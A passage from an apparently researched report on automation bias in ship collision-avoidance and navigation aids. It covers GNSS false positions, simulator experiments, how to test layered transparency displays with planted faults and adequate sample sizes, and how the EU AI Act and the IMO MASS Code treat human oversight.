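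The display also needs a rule for when to use the input again. Raymaker and colleagues closed an episode only after 120 minutes without an anomaly, because about 60% of the gaps between events were shorter than that. A display that cleared its warning at the first good fix would often have to show it again soon after. But two hours is a long time to go without route advice. A better rule might be to restore the advice once the officer has confirmed the position with an independent fix, and to keep a note such as "GNSS false 40 minutes ago" on the screen for the rest of the two hours.

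### Official guidance and what crews noticed

In Guidance Note 719, issued on 1 October 2026, the UK's MCA reports a marked increase in GNSS interference, particularly in the Black Sea, the Baltic, the Gulf region and parts of East Asia. It concludes that GNSS is "no longer universally available at certain locations", as quoted in Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). The agency asks shipowners, ports and crews to review their contingency arrangements and keep up navigation practices that do not depend on GNSS. Alternatives to GNSS are under development, but many will probably not be widely available soon. The Coast Guard abandoned Loran-C, the service that showed the Royal Majesty's correct position, in US waters in 2010.

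Admiralty (2025), the UK's official chart publisher, recommends taking manual fixes on known objects, overlaying radar on the chart, comparing GNSS with dead reckoning and comparing measured with charted depth. Software could run all of these checks continuously except the manual fix. Advance warning of GPS tests would also help. The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule, but Haley and Goward think many mariners off Long Beach may not have known about the test that probably affected them. A decision aid could load such notices and display "GPS test planned here tonight" before the ship arrives.

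This advice assumes that crews can recognise a false position by traditional methods. Castro (2022) tested this in *PNT Resilience and the impact of satellite radio positioning disruptions*, using a simulator and six Portuguese navy teams (42 people). Each team navigated into Lisbon, a port they knew well. On the second leg, Castro shifted the GNSS position 600 metres to the west, and afterwards jammed the signal. Five teams noticed the false position within three minutes. The sixth took nine minutes and reported false positions throughout the leg. In an earlier trial run with three groups of cadets, one group never noticed the shift.

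The results are encouraging for well-staffed bridges, but they are close to a best case. The error appeared all at once and was nearly 12 standard deviations, so the consistency check above would have caught it immediately. The teams also had landmarks on all sides and several people taking bearings, while a merchant officer may have only a lookout to help. Nobody has run the same test with a drift of 0.1 metres per second, which would be a much better way to measure how much an alarm or a layered display could help.

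Two of the six teams kept taking visual fixes throughout, and only they did better than average on every measure of how well they stayed on the planned route. They had also completed a full training programme two months earlier, so either the habit or the training could explain their performance. Trust questionnaire scores did not distinguish the good teams from the weaker ones. The team that took nine minutes to notice the false position had one of the two highest average scores for self-rated situation awareness, although the differences between teams were small.

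## Testing whether the display reduces automation bias

The Lisbon exercise shows the basic method for testing a display, which is to plant a fault and record what the operators do and how long they take. A test of a layered display also needs comparison groups, because an officer who makes a mistake with the aid might have made the same mistake without it.

### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a manufacturer wants to test the collision-avoidance display from the earlier sections. Officers would work through the same simulated encounters in one of six conditions:

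- No aid, only the usual radar, AIS and chart
- The aid's recommended action alone
- The action and the reasons for it
- The action and its uncertainty
- The action and the sensor data
- The action with all three layers

Comparing operators who have no aid with operators who see only the recommended action shows which errors the aid prevents and which it causes. Comparing the action alone with each single-layer condition shows what that layer adds. The manufacturer also has to test all the layers together, because one layer can reduce the benefit of another. In the RoboLeader experiment, adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit of giving reasons.

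The aid's advice should be correct in most encounters and wrong in some, for example when it recommends a turn to avoid a ship that exists only in a falsified AIS message. In others, the aid should give no warning of a fault, as when ship A's AIS position is 0.4 miles too far south or the GNSS position drifts by 0.1 metres per second. The officers need an independent way to discover every planted fault, such as a radar echo or a depth reading, because otherwise they could catch it only by luck.

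In a few encounters, the sensors should conflict but the advice should still be correct. Otherwise, a display that made officers reject advice at every small mismatch would appear to work very well.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Commission errors | Share of wrong recommendations that officers follow |
| Omission errors | Share of silent failures that officers miss |
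| Wrongly rejected advice | Share of correct recommendations that officers reject |
| Detection delay | Time from the start of the fault until the officer says or does something that shows they have recognised it |
| Checking | Which layers and instruments the officer consults before deciding |
| Workload | The officer's own rating, and performance on a second task such as answering radio calls |

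Average detection delay can be misleading because some officers never notice the fault. If five out of ten officers notice after two minutes and five never do, the average among those who noticed is two minutes. If all ten notice after six minutes with a second display, that display would look worse, although it is probably much safer. The evaluator should instead report how many officers had noticed by the last moment at which they could still act safely.

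The evaluator should count a check only if the officer used a source that the fault does not affect, so comparing two GNSS receivers does not count when the GNSS position is false. The evaluator should also record what officers do after they reject advice, since rejecting a bad turn to starboard helps little if the officer's own choice is just as bad.

Evaluators then have to weight the error rates by how often the aid is expected to be wrong at sea, which is usually much less often than in a test. Suppose a layer reduces agreement with wrong advice from 70% to 50%, but raises rejection of correct advice from 5% to 10%. In a simulator where 30% of recommendations are wrong, every 1,000 recommendations would bring 60 fewer commission errors and 35 more wrong rejections. On a ship where only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, the same layer would prevent one commission error and cause about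 50 wrong rejections per 1,000 recommendations. The simulator totals alone would therefore overstate the layer's benefit, though it might still be worth having, since an officer who rejects good advice often finds another safe manoeuvre.

### Why trust ratings are not enough

Calibrated reliance depends on how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. A single trust rating cannot show both rates, though such ratings are easy to collect and manufacturers like to quote them.

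Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 recommendations from an aid that is right 90% of the time. The first follows 95% of the correct recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones, while the second follows 90% of both. Both officers follow 90% of the recommendations overall and could easily give the aid the same trust rating, but the first follows 45 wrong recommendations and the second follows 90.

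Usability and trust ratings may help predict whether crews will use an aid or switch it off, but they can be misleading as a measure of safety. The RoboLeader display with the fewest commission errors also had the lowest ratings for both usability and trust.

### The hostile-ship experiment

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, measured trust and reliance in a task resembling naval surveillance. They analysed data from 126 people recruited online, after excluding two who had paid little attention.

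Each participant moved their own ship around a screen with six others. One of the six was hostile and responded to the participant's moves, either by hunting (approaching) or by shadowing (copying the moves to keep its distance). The other five followed their own plans. About a quarter of all movements were random, so a single move was weak evidence. The participant had to name the hostile ship and its behaviour after between 5 and 35 moves. A random guess would have been right about 8% of the time.

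The aid counted how often each ship had moved as a hunter or a shadower would, and from the sixth move onwards highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow. It became more reliable as evidence built up, and was right 87% of the time on average. Half the participants also saw a line of text below the traffic picture explaining the highlight, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of its last 15 moves.

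Each participant did eight trials without the aid, 16 with it and two more without it. With the aid, accuracy rose from roughly 50% to 75%, and participants needed about 16 moves per trial instead of 20. They would have done even better if they had always accepted the highlighted ship and then identified its behaviour correctly.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
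| Agreement with all advice | 86% | 88% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 68% | 74% |

The increase in trust was statistically significant, but neither difference in agreement was. A manufacturer that measured only trust would have reported that explanations worked, although they had no detectable effect on the errors that matter.

Patton and colleagues conclude that participants did not follow the aid blindly, because they agreed with wrong advice less often than the aid was right. This is a weak benchmark, and a better one would be how often people without the aid chose the same wrong ship. The paper does not give that figure, but it was presumably far below 71%, the average agreement with wrong advice across both groups.

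The published averages also show roughly how the participants' errors were divided. Participants agreed with the aid on 87% of all trials and on 71% of those where it was wrong, so they must have agreed on about 89% of those where it was right. They therefore followed wrong advice on about 9% of all trials and rejected correct advice on about another 9%. The explanation seems to have reduced neither kind of error, though a good one could have reduced either.

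The experiment leaves open whether explanations affect agreement with wrong advice. Based on the test statistic, they could plausibly reduce it by up to about 8 percentage points or increase it by up to about 20. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a small improvement and a substantial harm are both possible.

The participants had no naval experience. Every trial contained a hostile ship, whereas a real watchkeeper may see none for weeks. The aid always highlighted something, so the experiment could not measure omission errors.

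### What happened when the aid was removed

In the last two trials, participants who had previously seen explanations were right 50% of the time, compared with 39% for the others. This difference could be due to chance. The two groups combined did worse than in the first eight trials, before they had used the aid.

Patton and colleagues had hoped for the opposite, because with the aid pointing to one ship, participants could watch it closely and learn what hunting and shadowing look like. They suggest that keeping track of all the ships' movements left participants with too little capacity to learn. They doubt that fatigue was responsible, because accuracy did not decline within each block of trials. However, no group completed all 26 trials without the aid, so the experiment cannot completely separate the effect of using it from the effect of time.

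An aid on a ship may have to withdraw its advice when the GNSS position is false or the sensors conflict. The officer then has to manage alone at a difficult moment, perhaps after months of help. A test of the display should therefore end with encounters in which the advice disappears, and should include officers who never had it. Each officer should face several of these encounters, because two trials per person are too few to tell whether an 11-point difference is real.

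### How many people a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer hopes that a layer will reduce agreement with wrong advice from 70% to 50%. If each person receives one wrong recommendation, each contributes a single yes or no. For two separate groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.7, *p*₂ is 0.5 and *p̄* is their average, 0.6. The factor 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that does not exist to 5%. The factor 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Then

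*n* = (1.96 × 0.693 + 0.84 × 0.678)² / 0.04 = 3.72 / 0.04, or about 93 people per group

Comparing the action alone with one layer therefore takes about 186 people. Testing all five conditions that include the aid would take 465, and somewhat more once the evaluator corrects for multiple comparisons. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 70% to 60%, would take about 356 people per group. Most of the maritime studies described so far had between four and 42 participants, so if one of them had found no difference in commission errors, that would have been very weak evidence that none existed.

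Giving each person several wrong recommendations reduces the number of people, but by less than it might seem. Some people nearly always check and others hardly ever do, so a person's second answer is partly predictable from their first. If ρ is the correlation between one person's answers and *m* is the number of wrong recommendations each person receives, the number of people per group becomes

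*n*ₘ = *n* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*

| Wrong recommendations per person | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 4 | 23 | 44 | 65 |
| 10 | 9 | 34 | 60 |

If answers from the same person are correlated at ρ = 0.3, the test needs at least about 28 participants per group, however many wrong recommendations each participant sees. An evaluator who treated ten answers from each of nine people as 90 independent answers would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

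Having every officer use both displays reduces the number of officers needed further, because each officer then serves as their own comparison. With four wrong recommendations on each display and ρ = 0.3, fewer than 20 officers in total might be enough. This is a realistic number to recruit, but the order in which officers use the displays can then affect the results. An officer who has just seen the sensor layer reveal a false ship may keep checking the radar after the layer is removed. Half of the officers should therefore start with each display, and the evaluator should also run a separate comparison using only the results from each officer's first display.

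Repeated failures also make the test less realistic. By the fourth wrong recommendation, officers know that the aid is unreliable and will probably check it more than they would at sea, where they might not have seen it fail for months. The first failure is the most realistic, but it provides the least data because each officer experiences it only once. Researchers could give officers a long run of ordinary encounters before the first fault, analyse responses to that fault separately, and pool the results from several simulators that use the same scenario.

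A manufacturer could also test in two stages, first using a large online sample of non-mariners to eliminate layouts that confuse almost everyone. This should be practical because Patton and colleagues needed only about 45 minutes from each of their online participants. Officers, who are scarcer, could then test the one or two designs that remain.

### What other experiments found

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the broadest summary, covers 17 experiments in fields where errors can be dangerous. It finds an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance without extra workload, both when people respond to a system's proposals and when they supervise it. Results varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

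In 2023, Sargent, Walters and Wickens published a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Patton and colleagues cite it as evidence that showing a system's reasoning typically improves performance, particularly when people respond to the system's suggestions, a situation close to that of an officer with a decision aid.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less favourable. One of its analyses combined ten studies of task performance and did not show that transparency improves average performance. The two meta-analyses do not necessarily contradict each other, because an estimate can be positive but too uncertain to exclude zero. Together, they suggest that any average benefit is modest or varies a lot between displays.

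Adding more layers of transparency does not reliably improve results. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five earlier studies and found that showing a system's reasoning generally improved performance, but showing further information sometimes made it worse. Trust ratings were especially inconsistent. In one study, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while in another it rose when the display included reasoning but not when uncertainty was added.

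The most realistic tests come from nuclear power. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full simulator of a power plant. In two, crews performed better with displays that showed what local automation was doing, such as the controllers and interlocks (devices that block unsafe actions) attached to individual parts of the plant. In the third, software carried out procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with them. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to software that acts as an agent.

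A collision-avoidance aid partly resembles both kinds of automation. When it picks a manoeuvre, it is like the procedure software, although the officer still has to carry the manoeuvre out. When it sets aside an AIS report or switches to dead reckoning, it is closer to an interlock that acts out of sight. Telling the officer about these hidden changes may therefore be more likely to help than explaining why the aid chose a turn. This inference rests on an analogy that nobody has tested on a ship's bridge.

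### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. The 34 navigators who gained situation awareness from transparency never had to reject a bad manoeuvre. Even measures of correct decisions can hide an increase in automation bias. Suppose people choose between two options with an aid that is right 75% of the time, and an explanation makes them follow both its correct and its wrong advice 10 percentage points more often. Following more correct advice raises overall accuracy by 7.5 points, and following more wrong advice lowers it by 2.5, for a net gain of 5 points. A review based on overall accuracy would count this as a success, although people make more commission errors.

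Something similar happened in the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, where extra reasoning helped students mainly by leading them to accept more correct advice. But this cannot explain the hostile-ship result, because accuracy did not improve there either.

Patton and colleagues suggest that their participants were too busy to use the explanations. Participants spent 2.3 seconds on the move when the text first appeared, up from 1.7 on the move before, so they seem to have noticed it, but they may have stopped reading it later. Workload alone doesn't explain the result, though. RoboLeader's users were also busy, but reasons reduced their commission errors. The students in the vehicle experiment had only one task, and extra reasoning did not help them reject wrong advice.

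A better explanation is that a layer helps when it supplies information people need and could not easily get themselves. In the hostile-ship experiment, the text named the highlighted ship's behaviour, but participants who picked the right ship already identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time. The text did not show how the other ships compared. A line such as "Ship 2 has matched 10 of 15 moves; ship 5 has matched 9" would have shown that the aid's choice was close. RoboLeader's reasons likewise had little effect when users could already see the hazards on both routes.

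This also partly fits the nuclear experiments, because the state of an interlock may be hard to discover without a display. But it is easy to decide after an experiment that the successful explanations were the useful ones. Designers should predict which explanations will be useful before the experiment by recording, for each planted fault, which item in the layer would expose it and whether the officer could see the same information elsewhere.

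The position of the information is another possible cause. Patton and colleagues put the text below the traffic picture and suspect that participants decided it was not worth the effort to look. The nuclear procedure software also had its own separate displays. Something else also differed in both experiments, so neither can show how much position matters.

An experiment could distinguish between two of these explanations. Researchers could give one group a reason that identifies the aid's errors and another group a reason that only describes the advice, and test both with and without a demanding second task. If workload is the main obstacle, both groups should do better without the second task. If the content of the reason matters more, the group with the useful reason should reject more wrong advice in both conditions, and the other group should gain little even when it has plenty of time.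 The experiment should also record participants' checking, because Loft and colleagues found that more information about an aid's reasoning led people to check less.

### What regulators require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capabilities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. These people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations.

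Requiring awareness sets a low standard, since the students in Skitka's study knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The article sets no maximum error rate, and a provider could try to satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning and some training. Results from a test with planted faults would be much better evidence that oversight works.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval later that month. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, but that the human-oversight duties have not changed.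 For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, the deadline is August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time.

Under IMO's MASS Code, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness before they take control. Remote operators should also take an active part in validating the system in realistic scenarios before it is certified. The Code does not require these scenarios to include wrong advice or silent failures, so a system could pass after encounters in which everything worked.

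Neither set of rules reaches most of the aids discussed here, at least not directly.

| Aid for | Article 14 of the AI Act | MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge officers | Probably not directly | Generally not, if the aid only advises |
| Remote operators | Probably not directly | Yes, on cargo ships to which the flag state applies the Code |
| Vessel traffic controllers | Unclear; Annex III names road traffic but not shipping | No |
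| Coastguard watchkeepers | Possibly, if the aid assesses people as well as vessels | No |
| Naval watchkeepers | No; the Act excludes purely military systems | No; the Code excludes warships |

Ship equipment is a special case under the AI Act because the EU has a separate directive for it. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical standards under that directive, but Article 14 does not bind manufacturers directly. An advisory program that no shipping convention requires may also fall outside the directive.

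The boundary of the MASS Code is not entirely clear. Its definition of "control action" includes acquiring and analysing information, so software that does only this without human intervention could arguably count as autonomous. But enhanced automation alone is not enough, and the Code applies only where the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a related tension in an advanced draft, which defined autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also required human oversight of them. Until flag states settle such questions, two ships with the same software could face different requirements.

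Regulators still have time to add a test of human error. IMO planned to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to prepare an experience-building phase for the voluntary Code. It will use the results to write the mandatory version, which it expects to adopt by July 2030. During this phase, companies could run drills with planted faults and report the error rates. The Code already calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions, kept for at least 30 days, but companies would also need to record which layers operators opened and when they noticed each fault.
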